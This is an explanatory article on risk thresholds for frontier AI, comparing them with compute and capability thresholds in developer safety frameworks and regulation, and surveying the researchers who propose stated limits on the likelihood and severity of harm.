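# Risk thresholds for frontier AI: proposals to state acceptable likelihood and severity of harm

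## What a risk threshold is and how it differs from a capability threshold

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a developer or regulator will accept from an AI system. For example, a rule might require that a model pose less than a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing a thousand deaths. The debate over such limits concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

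Most of these companies rely on a different kind of limit, adding safeguards once tests show that a model can do something dangerous enough. Risk management researchers, chiefly at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the non-profit SaferAI and UC Berkeley, propose that developers also state how much risk they accept.

### Risk and its parts

Risk combines the likelihood and severity of a harm. Severity needs a unit, usually deaths or money. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Likelihood needs a reference period, the unit of time or activity to which a probability applies. A one-in-a-thousand chance per model release comes to about one in two hundred per year for a company that releases five models a year.

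The meaning of a risk threshold also depends on whether it refers to residual risk, which remains once safeguards are in place, or marginal risk, which a model adds to the danger that would exist without it. OpenAI's framework applies the idea of marginal risk when selecting which dangers to track. It requires that people could not already cause the harm at the same scale or cost with tools such as those available in 2021. To quantify either kind of risk, an analyst needs a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model could lead to harm, in which each step can be assigned a probability.

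### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model. Developers can measure it easily and forecast it before training starts, which makes it attractive to lawmakers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recounts that both the EU AI Act and a 2023 US executive order used compute to single out models for extra scrutiny. The US order was rescinded in January 2025. Compute is only loosely linked to harm. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, points out that better algorithms can yield a dangerous model from less compute, while a rule based on compute alone would catch some large models with harmless abilities.

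A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which further safeguards become necessary. The Forum's example is a model that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Ability is more closely related to harm than compute is, and testers can measure it now. But ability tests don't account for the circumstances in which people will use the model after release.

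A risk threshold directly limits the estimated harm. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, based on long records of failures. AI developers have no such records. The Forum adds that AI may fail in ways nobody has seen before, and that interactions between people and technology are hard to model. Raman and colleagues point out that an honest estimate of the risk of a rare or novel catastrophe may give a very broad range of plausible values, which is little help in setting a threshold.

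Koessler and colleagues at GovAI argued in 2024 for defining thresholds primarily in terms of risk, as Raman and colleagues report. They would still use compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and capability to determine whether a developer must add safety measures before a high-stakes step such as a release. Compute and capability both approximate risk, which is the better standard in principle but is still too hard to estimate for a developer to rely on it alone.

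Besides these three, the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) lists the setting in which a system operates and its degree of autonomy as possible measures.

### Safety frameworks and the if-then form

Developers put their thresholds into safety frameworks, which are published policies for managing severe risks from their models. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, and nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research organisation that helped originate the idea of these frameworks.

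Most frameworks are built around a conditional promise that if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or even development until it is. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the early versions, gives a full example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious person until they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. If a model has this ability, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from extracting such advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release the model, or even keep it.

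It is hard to test whether a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and basic equipment, ask them to build the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model, but nobody can run it. Testers therefore use easier tests, such as written questions on biology. A model that does badly on these probably lacks the dangerous ability, but doing well doesn't show that a model has it. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, so that safeguards become due when tests suggest the ability is near, before anyone has shown that it is present.

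Capability thresholds come from reasoning about harm, even when developers give no probability for it. In the framework text that METR quotes, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one of them. Such a procedure does not establish how likely the harm would be once a model had those abilities.

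### What developers promised in Seoul

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more have joined since. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to explain how it chose them. It would continue to develop and deploy a model only if it judged that residual risk would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguards could keep the risk that low, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

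This commitment is worded in terms of risk, but the companies may define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other relevant factors, so long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. A company can therefore keep the commitment without publishing a probability of harm.

Governments from 27 nations also agreed at the close of the summit to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article published on the OECD's AI policy site after the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, still listed as open questions how to measure each type of threshold and what should happen when a model crosses one.

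Later rules also start from capability. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define risk tiers by what models can do, and may add risk estimates. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. METR quotes both provisions.

### One danger written two ways

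The two rules below, both about AI-assisted cyberattacks, show the difference. The first condenses part of the "Critical" cybersecurity level in OpenAI's framework. The second is invented, and its numbers only illustrate the form such a rule could take.

For example, a capability threshold could require a developer to halt further development if a model with access to tools can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems. The halt would last until the developer had specified adequate safeguards.

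A risk threshold could require that, with safeguards in place, the chance that a model contributes to a cyberattack causing at least $200 billion of damage stay below 1 in 1,000 per year.

The capability threshold specifies a skill and a duty that applies when a model has it. OpenAI's entry also describes a catastrophe that could result from the hacking of military or industrial systems, but gives no probability. The risk threshold specifies an amount of damage and the maximum probability of that damage over a set period. To check a model against the risk threshold, an assessor must consider the model's skill, but also how many people will try to misuse the model, how well their targets defend themselves, and how many harmful requests the safeguards stop.

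A made-up example shows how much these can matter. Suppose that 20 capable groups a year try to use the model for a very large attack. Safeguards stop 95% of the attempts, and one in 200 of the rest causes damage of $200 billion or more. The expected number of such attacks is 20 × 0.05 × 0.005, or 0.005 per year. At numbers this small, that is roughly a 1 in 200 chance per year, five times the limit. If better safeguards stop 99.5% of attempts, the chance falls to 1 in 2,000 and the model is within the limit, though its abilities haven't changed. If wider access then raises the number of groups from 20 to 100, the chance rises to 1 in 400 and the model is over the limit again.

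A model can therefore exceed the capability threshold but stay within the risk threshold if its safeguards are strong and few people can access it. Conversely, a model below the capability threshold could breach the risk threshold if a great many attackers used it against weak targets. Nobody can observe a yearly probability directly, so the proposals translate it into measurable key risk indicators, such as a score on a hacking test, and key control indicators, such as the share of harmful requests blocked.

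OpenAI had to apply its real threshold in the summer of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. The company tightened security, paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls, and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent, including during training. It was applying the buffer, since it acted on a possibility. On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold, making it the first the company had placed at that level. The August announcement described what Astra might be able to do and which safeguards would follow, but it did not estimate the likelihood of a severe attack, which a capability threshold did not require. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules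 after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by then the company had also begun to rewrite the framework itself.

### Numbers, bands and words

Risk thresholds vary in precision. A quantitative threshold gives figures for both likelihood and severity, as the invented cyber limit does. A semi-quantitative threshold uses bands or scores. For example, a developer might divide likelihood and severity into five ranges each, arrange them in a grid, and mark the cells it will not accept. One of these cells might cover attacks costing $10 billion to $100 billion with a yearly chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. A qualitative threshold uses only words, such as a requirement that a catastrophic cyberattack be "very unlikely". People can agree on such wording quickly, but two assessors may take it to mean probabilities that differ tenfold.

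On this scale, OpenAI's framework does contain a qualitative limit on risk. Once a model reaches the "High" level, the company may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. What counts as sufficient is a matter of judgment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses developers' safety practices, criticises the fuller frameworks from five leading companies because they still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. Raman and colleagues favour a mixture, in which developers map the likelihood of bad outcomes against levels of severity and supplement the estimates with qualitative assessment.

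A threshold can be numerical without being a risk threshold. METR observes that xAI and the coding company Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. A maximum benchmark score sets a precise limit on a model's ability but does not specify a likelihood of harm.

Organizations use the term "risk threshold" inconsistently. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four "tracked risk categories". The company could release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only at high or below. OpenAI placed its o1-preview model at the "medium risk threshold" for biology because the model could help experts plan the production of known biological threats, which is a capability. OpenAI's 2025 version calls these levels capability thresholds. Meta's framework, as METR quotes it, has high and moderate "risk thresholds"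 that depend on how much a model helps someone carry out a given attack, so they too are closer to capability thresholds. SaferAI uses the term "risk tolerance" for a limit stated as likelihood and severity.

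## The researchers behind the proposals, 2023 to 2026

The case for risk thresholds in AI comes from a fairly small group of researchers who looked at how other dangerous industries manage risk and asked why AI companies did not do the same. Most of them work at GovAI, the Paris-based SaferAI, UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), or the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

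### Borrowing from older industries

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (July 2023), Koessler and Schuett, both then at GovAI, reviewed how finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories assess risk. They picked ten techniques that could help companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. They most strongly recommended risk taxonomies, the Delphi technique and risk matrices. A risk taxonomy helps a company notice dangers it would otherwise miss. The Delphi technique collects and combines forecasts from experts, who can take part anonymously. A risk matrix is the grid of likelihood and severity that semi-quantitative thresholds are based on.

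Koessler and Schuett wrote that risk professionals in other fields would find the techniques obvious, and that companies would still need to test models for dangerous capabilities. They left out fault trees, which trace an accident back to its causes, and event trees, which trace it forward to its consequences. Both are standard tools in nuclear safety, but Koessler and Schuett thought they might be too simple on their own for harms that arise from interactions between technology, politics and markets.

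Two months earlier, for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and other GovAI researchers had sent 92 experts 50 statements about what AI companies should do. They received 51 replies, about half from people at AI companies. About 98% of respondents agreed that companies should assess a model's risks before deploying it. Another statement, close to the later idea of a risk threshold, was that companies should publish their views on the risks and benefits of AGI, "including the level of risk they are willing to take in its development". Average agreement with this statement was 1.4 on a scale from −2 to 2, about the same as the average for all 50 statements.

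Judging by the replies, the field also had little contact with professional risk management at the time. A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" to the statement that companies should adopt an enterprise risk management framework, such as the international standard ISO 31000. This was the highest share for any statement, and Schuett and colleagues suspected that many respondents had never come across such frameworks. They acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they already knew, and suggested that later surveys include people from safety engineering, aviation and nuclear power.

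### From criticism to proposals

Siméon Campos, later the first author of SaferAI's framework, used the comparison with other industries to attack safety frameworks, which were then usually called "responsible scaling policies". On 25 October 2023, weeks after the first one appeared, he published *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* under the username simeon_c. He complained that these policies skipped the usual first step of risk management, setting a risk threshold.

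He also proposed a way to find out how much risk the policies allowed. A panel of risk managers, AI specialists and forecasters would consider a model at Anthropic's third safety level, which he described as close to catastrophically dangerous. They would estimate the yearly chance that each of five named states would steal it, and then the chance that someone would use a stolen copy to build biological weapons or mount large cyberattacks. The panel would publish its methods and results.

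Campos said he had spent four to six months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power, and a few dozen hours on the scaling policies. He conceded that the ISO standards he preferred were weak, and that specialists from the medical device industry thought them extremely weak. He recommended Koessler and Schuett's review and a guide from Berkeley as better starting points.

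The Berkeley guide, by Anthony Barrett and others, adapted the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, to general-purpose models. NIST had recommended that companies define "risk tolerances" but gave them little help doing so. Raman and colleagues at Berkeley later addressed that problem directly in their recommendations on intolerable risk.

In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared company policy with government guidance, and SaferAI published its own analysis. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues cite both in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) to show that company policies departed from risk management norms without clear justification. The policies had no well-defined risk threshold, no quantitative or even semi-quantitative assessment, and no systematic search for risks.

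GovAI developed the criticism into a proposal in June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit. Koessler, Schuett and Markus Anderljung wrote the paper, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (a later article on the OECD's site has the same title). They found an extensive literature on risk thresholds in other industries but only tangential academic work on risk thresholds for AI. They proposed that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, as long as risk estimates remain unreliable.

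In February 2025, SaferAI published the framework by Campos and colleagues, a full procedure for turning a risk threshold into measurable targets for capabilities and safeguards. In April, CARMA published *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), which gives a method for producing the risk estimates that a threshold requires. The method adapts a technique that came to prominence during the Apollo space programme. Analysts use that technique on a nuclear plant by breaking a possible accident into a sequence of events, estimating the chance of each, and combining these into a probability of damage to the reactor core.

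Probabilistic risk assessment usually depends on records of how often components fail, and a neural network has no comparable components. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to work through a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular domains, and its "affordances", such as the tools it can use. For each, the assessor traces how it could lead to harm in society, estimates the harm's likelihood and severity in broad bands, for example a factor of ten wide, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each judgment. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card showing the level of risk, but decision-makers must still supply the criterion for accepting it.

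### Two lists of open problems

In February 2026, 29 authors from 16 organisations, none of them a leading AI developer, published *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026). They covered the whole risk management process in five stages, from planning to mitigation, and listed the unanswered questions at each stage and who should work on them. They deliberately proposed no solutions.

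Five of their questions concern setting and applying limits on risk:

- How can developers define acceptable risk in a way that is tied to actual harms?
- How can anyone compare risks, or notice them accumulating across the industry, when companies measure marginal risk against different baselines?
- How should a developer weigh competing aims when uncertainty is high and many effects are hard to quantify?
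- How can developers apply their criteria consistently enough for outsiders to compare them?
- How should a developer combine separate risks into an overall verdict?

The baseline question matters because a company may judge each new model against its own previous model or a competitor's. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, all of them can pass while the total danger keeps rising. On the last question, Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a model unacceptable overall when its many other risks are acceptable.

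Researchers also disagree about which harms a threshold can cover. Ziosi and colleagues note that Raman and colleagues propose thresholds for discrimination, deception and socioeconomic harm, while the legal scholar Karen Yeung sees serious difficulties in translating such harms into the terms of risk management.

Ziosi and colleagues label each problem by its cause: a lack of scientific consensus, a poor fit with established risk management, or a failure to implement what people already agree on. They put none of the five questions about limits under lack of consensus, which is debatable. A developer that considers risk estimates too unreliable to act on would probably reply that the necessary science is missing. Ziosi and colleagues themselves list a lack of consensus as the obstacle to building comprehensive risk models, and without such models nobody can tell whether a system is within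 a numerical limit.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues published the second inventory, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, in September 2026, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They focused on catastrophic misuse, through cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some forms of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Their agenda covers how to structure a risk model, how much it should include, what evidence to use, how to check it, and who should be in charge of it.

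Jackson and colleagues identify incomplete coverage as the most serious problem for thresholds. An analyst can model only some of the ways an AI system might cause harm, so the estimate may be a lower bound on the total risk. Suppose, hypothetically, that the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year and the modelled scenarios add up to 1 in 2,000. The system appears to be within the limit, but if the unmodelled scenarios add another 1 in 1,000, the true figure is about 1 in 670 and the system is over it. A lower bound can therefore show that a system breaches a threshold but not that it complies. Jackson and colleagues conclude that thresholds may need conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, and they know of no objective test for when a set of scenarios is complete enough.

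Checking the estimates is no easier, since there are no past AI catastrophes to compare them with. The workshop suggested two partial substitutes, though neither establishes that the final probability is right. One is to compare single steps of a risk model with controlled experiments, such as trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers. The other is to vary the inputs and see whether the conclusions hold.

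Participants doubted that more detailed models would help while data are so scarce, since detail can give a false impression of accuracy. They preferred to run several models with different assumptions and compare the results. Two models might give different figures for expected yearly damage but still rank the same safeguards in the same order. Such agreement helps a company choose between safeguards but does little to show whether the company is under a limit, which depends on the absolute figure.

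A system in which developers register their thresholds in advance would probably need clear procedures and simpler, more repeatable models than exploratory research does. Some participants wanted developers to build the baseline models and outside evaluators to challenge them with independent information. Others liked the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines results from independently developed models. They also noted that governments have put political pressure on the panel. AI companies, too, have strong commercial reasons to press for low risk estimates.

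### Influence on companies, standards and law

Members of the group have helped write the rules they study. When Campos published his criticism in 2023, he had worked on AI standards for about ten months in the European body CEN-CENELEC and the international body ISO/IEC. Marta Ziosi, first author of the February 2026 paper, and GovAI's Anderljung vice-chaired working groups that drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

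The Code reflects some of this thinking. Ziosi and colleagues describe it as requiring developers to model and estimate risks, and to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities and for safeguards that users circumvent. But the Code defines its risk tiers by capability, so the researchers' presence did not make risk thresholds the main legal test. Their influence is also hard to separate from that of ISO standards and older product safety law, which already used the same concepts.

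SaferAI has worked more directly with developers. It helped write the safety framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that signed the Seoul commitments. In July 2026, SaferAI published lessons from an external review of a Google DeepMind safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given setting. The reviewers included Robin Bloomfield, who was already writing about safety cases for other technologies in the 1990s.

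This access gives SaferAI practical knowledge that a purely academic group would lack, but it also creates a possible conflict of interest, because SaferAI publishes ratings of developers' frameworks. The workshop's advice was that no organisation should provide services to a developer and later audit it. A rating is less formal than an audit, but if SaferAI rated G42, it would be judging a document it helped to write, and readers should discount the rating accordingly.

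### How independent the agreement is

There are fewer independent opinions than papers. Four of the eleven people who wrote the September 2026 paper had also signed the February one: Nada Madkour of Berkeley, Anna Katariina Wisakanto of CARMA, and Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI. Jackson and colleagues cite another joint paper, which three of these four co-wrote, to support the statement that nobody agrees on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. The February paper presents the SaferAI and CARMA frameworks as examples of emerging good work, and four of its authors had written one or the other.

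The September paper also compares two "leading proposals" for modelling risk. Murray was the lead author of one and Krystal Jackson of the other, and they wrote the comparison with Deepika Raman, a co-author of Jackson's proposal, so all three were calling their own work leading. They are well placed to explain the methods, and they list weaknesses of Jackson's in some detail.

Similar ties date back to 2023. Koessler helped with research for that year's survey and gave feedback on it before publishing the review with Schuett. Robert Trager answered the survey while working at GovAI, which ran it. He is now at Oxford and is the last author of the February 2026 paper. Jessica Newman of Berkeley also answered the survey and signed that paper. CARMA thanked Campos and Madkour in its 2025 acknowledgements.

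The papers give little information about their funding. Koessler worked on the 2023 review during a GovAI fellowship. The acknowledgements in the survey and in both 2026 papers list individuals but no funder. Two of the 33 survey respondents who agreed to be named, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was a major funder of AI risk research, including GovAI's. Karnofsky later set out the if-then commitments for which advocates of risk thresholds want a firmer basis, so having a funder in common does not mean that people agree.

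Such overlap is normal in a young field, and the authors are open about much of it. Ziosi and colleagues state that the listed authors do not necessarily endorse everything in the paper. Still, one list of problems with 29 authors is weaker evidence of consensus than 29 separate assessments would be. A workshop is also weaker evidence when its organisers chose the guests and wrote up the results.

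Regulators of aviation, nuclear power and shipping provide better support for the basic idea than the group does, because they adopted risk thresholds long before anyone proposed them for AI and had no stake in this debate. Their experience shows that an industry can work with stated limits on harm, but not whether anyone can estimate AI risk well enough to apply such limits. Most of the people who have studied that question closely belong to the group described here. Its members disagree about how firm a threshold should be. GovAI would let it inform a developer's decisions without determining them, while SaferAI wants developers to commit to a level of risk that they will not exceed.

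## The charge that capability thresholds lack a stated justification

GovAI and SaferAI nevertheless both complain that current capability thresholds let a developer release a frontier model, and so accept some chance of severe harm, without disclosing how large that chance is.

### Accepting a risk without stating it

Suppose a developer decides that once a model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, it will release the model only with filters that block harmful requests. The filters will sometimes fail, so some risk remains. By releasing the model under this rule, the developer accepts that risk, whether or not anyone has estimated it. Unless the developer states how much risk it will accept, outsiders cannot judge whether the amount is reasonable or notice when it rises.

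Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of GovAI argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies "necessarily accept some level of risk" when they decide to train or release a model. In their example, a company that releases a model accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the model's instructions. The company accepts this risk even if nobody there has calculated the figure.

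Campos and colleagues at SaferAI describe the same situation as a relationship between the tolerated risk, the model's capabilities and the strength of the safeguards, in which any two determine the third. A developer that has chosen a capability threshold and the safeguards to go with it has therefore also chosen a risk tolerance, but most outsiders cannot tell what it is. In aviation, by contrast, the US regulator publishes its limit on catastrophic failures, so anyone who finds it too lenient can object. The limit is less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft.

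Unstated limits are also hard to track because developers keep revising their policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the February 2026 version merged two thresholds for models that automate AI research. The lower threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The remaining one is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic no longer promises to explain, once a model reaches the lower threshold, how it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Readers can see that this part of the policy became more lenient, but neither threshold has a probability attached, so they cannot tell whether the accepted chance of a catastrophe rose by a tenth or tenfold.

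Campos and colleagues fear that without a clear risk tolerance, risk will keep rising as capabilities grow and safeguards become less adequate. Ziosi and colleagues add that when thresholds leave out external factors, such as who might attack, it is harder for developers to work out how strong a safeguard should be, or to defend their choice afterwards.

### Possible harm and likely harm

When GovAI published its paper in 2024, three companies had frameworks with capability thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They seemed to set the thresholds mostly by considering whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, with little attention to how likely the harm was. Anthropic planned to take likelihood into account later.

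Newer documents still use parts of this approach. OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger include plausibility, which requires only an identifiable causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its critical levels at the minimum capabilities needed for severe harm, regardless of how likely that harm is at those levels.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung warn that capability thresholds that ignore likelihood can be too strict, because would-be attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defences. Such thresholds can also be too lax when many attackers have easy access.

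A hypothetical example shows both errors. Two models can each guide a novice through making a known pathogen, so both cross the same capability threshold. The developer's policy requires safeguards that stop 95% of harmful attempts. Model A is available only to vetted laboratories in one country, while Model B is available worldwide to anyone with a credit card. Each group that gains access makes one such attempt a year.

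| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Groups within reach that want such a weapon | 10 | 25 |
| Share of them that gain access | 20% | 80% |
| Attempts per year | 2 | 20 |
| Share of attempts that safeguards stop | 95% | 95% |
| Chance that a remaining attempt kills over 1,000 people | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |
| Yearly chance of such an attack | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 500 |

The models have the same dangerous ability and the same safeguards, but Model B is ten times as risky as Model A. If the developer had set a risk limit of 1 in 1,000 per year, Model A would need safeguards that stopped only 75% of attempts, while Model B would need ones that stopped 97.5%. The 95% rule is therefore stricter than necessary for A and too lax for B.

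The example also complicates SaferAI's three-way relationship, because capabilities and safeguards determine the level of risk only once an analyst has settled who might attack and how easily they can get in. Campos and colleagues partly allow for this by asking developers to monitor outside conditions, such as growing criminal use of language models. A developer that relies on a capability threshold alone, however, accepts whatever level of risk circumstances produce, which is arguably worse than adopting a fixed but unstated level of risk.

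Developers do consider circumstances at a later stage. When a model reaches one of Google's critical levels for misuse, the company decides whether to release it by weighing how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, what other public models can already do, and how often and how badly similar events have caused harm. Google could therefore treat Models A and B differently. OpenAI also evaluates how likely severe harm is under the actual conditions of deployment, including safeguards. GovAI's criticism thus applies more to how companies set thresholds than to how they decide on releases.

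Even at the release stage, neither company specifies how much risk may remain. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis and aims for safeguards proportionate to the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary on OpenAI's 2025 policy, says the general direction of the misuse safeguards is fine but that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

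Google's procedure also has a gap for models that reach none of its capability levels. It treats them as acceptable on the grounds that they should not be able to contribute substantially to severe harm. This judgment does not account for how widely a model is released or how many attackers might gain access.

### GovAI's case for stating the limit as risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung offer five arguments for risk thresholds. Their main one is that a risk threshold applies directly to harm, which falls largely on people who have no say in the developer's decisions. A rule about compute or capability may single out a model or skill that turns out to be harmless. A limit on deaths or economic damage avoids that mistake, though a bad risk estimate can still lead the developer to the wrong decision.

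GovAI also expects risk thresholds to help developers spread their efforts more consistently. Cyberattacks and biological weapons require quite different capability tests, and nobody can say whether a score on one represents as much danger as a score on the other. Expected deaths or dollar losses can serve as a common unit. If a company's biological threshold allows a 1 in 500 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths and its cyber threshold allows a 1 in 50,000 yearly chance of the same toll, the company would probably save more lives by moving staff from cyber to biological safeguards. GovAI concedes, however, that this benefit requires only risk estimates. A company could compare the two figures and move its staff without setting a limit.

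A threshold attaches a consequence to a risk estimate. Without one, a company can commission an estimate, read it and carry on as before. If the company has set a limit in advance, it must respond to an estimate above that limit, in the simplest case by stopping until it has reduced the risk. This argument is strongest for a binding threshold and somewhat weaker if the threshold only informs decisions, as GovAI recommends for now.

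Another argument for risk thresholds is that they can be set before the risk is estimated. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to decide that the estimated risk is acceptable, and a limit set beforehand prevents this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees the same advantage in the EU's Code of Practice, which lets developers choose their own level of acceptable risk but not adjust it just before a release. However, the Code's tiers are defined by capability, so the benefit comes from committing early, and capability thresholds can provide it too.

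A developer that has committed early to a limit can no longer change it, but may try to manipulate the risk estimate instead, as GovAI acknowledges. One of GovAI's remedies is to have separate assessors each estimate one stage of a biological attack, from the initial idea to the weapon's release, so that none of them controls the total. Capability thresholds create a similar temptation. Williams and Freund report that one reason Anthropic gave for rewriting its policy was that reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it.

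GovAI's remaining argument is that safeguards for AI are changing quickly, so a regulator that prescribes particular ones may lock in measures that soon look outdated. With a risk threshold, a regulator can specify the result and let companies find the cheapest or most effective way to achieve it. However, compliance is harder to check. Inspectors can fairly easily check whether a company has installed a required filter, but with a risk threshold they have to examine each company's reasoning case by case and may need to produce their own estimates.

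### The explanations developers already give

Capability thresholds do have some stated justification. OpenAI publishes a threat model for each danger it tracks, setting out the capability, the harm that could follow and the safeguards required. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known threats, which could lead to more frequent attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups. One way to reach the "Critical" threshold is to enable an expert to develop a new agent comparable to the most dangerous ones on the US health authorities' list. OpenAI worries that such an agent could kill millions and that society has few defences against it.

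A biologist could dispute any of this, for instance by arguing that novices usually fail at laboratory work for reasons that written advice cannot fix. Explanations that experts can challenge in this way are justifications, even without numbers. They partly meet the Seoul commitments, which also call for specific examples of situations where a model would pose intolerable risk.

But a threat model of this kind explains why a capability calls for safeguards without establishing how good they have to be. OpenAI's biology entry refers to a significant increase in the likelihood of attacks but gives neither the starting likelihood nor the size of the increase, so readers cannot work out how much of the added danger the safeguards must remove.

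The EU's rules require more, though not a probability. Under the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice, developers must justify their criteria for acceptable risk and show how applying them keeps risk acceptable. For each model, they must then give the EU's AI Office a detailed argument that the risk is acceptable, including the safety margin they allowed and the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would no longer hold. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a word such as "moderate" can be enough for the required risk estimate. Stating the conditions that would undermine the argument is useful in itself because it gives a regulator something to watch for after release.

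Anthropic has also begun to explain its reasoning more fully since GovAI's paper. Its Risk Reports, introduced in February 2026, assess both overall and marginal risk and give the company's reasons for going ahead. In the same revision, however, Anthropic removed its earlier language about keeping risks below acceptable levels, so outsiders have less of a standard to hold it to.

Stating a threshold as a number doesn't guarantee a better justification. A developer might announce a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 per year and an estimate of 1 in 20,000, when the evidence is compatible with anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. The estimate would appear to show compliance, but the true risk could be a hundred times the limit. An honest threat model would probably be more useful to readers than such an estimate.

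This objection applies more to estimating risk than to setting a limit on it. The likelihood of a catastrophe depends on facts that may be very hard to establish, but the likelihood society should tolerate is a value judgment, which a developer can state before it has reliable measurements. GovAI accepts that this judgment is difficult because it involves the value of a human life, the interests of future generations and the right degree of caution under uncertainty. But companies already make it implicitly each time they release a model, and GovAI sees the difficulty as a reason to begin the discussion early.

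A stated limit can be useful even when nobody can yet check compliance, because people can dispute the figure. Campos and colleagues give, as an example of a risk tolerance, a maximum 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Many readers would find 10% alarmingly high, but they would have no figure to dispute if a developer only promised to minimise the risk "sufficiently".

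The charge therefore holds only in a narrower form than its usual wording. Developers give reasons for treating certain capabilities as dangerous, and some weigh likelihood before a release, but they generally do not state how much risk they would accept once safeguards are in place. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI 0% on expressing its risk tolerance in fully quantitative terms.

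Developers could fill this gap without claiming much precision by using risk bands a factor of ten wide. In the example above, Model A would fall between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per year, and Model B between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would allow A and rule out B. But B's risk is only twice that limit, so an estimate three times too low would allow B as well.

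## Units, reference periods and aggregation

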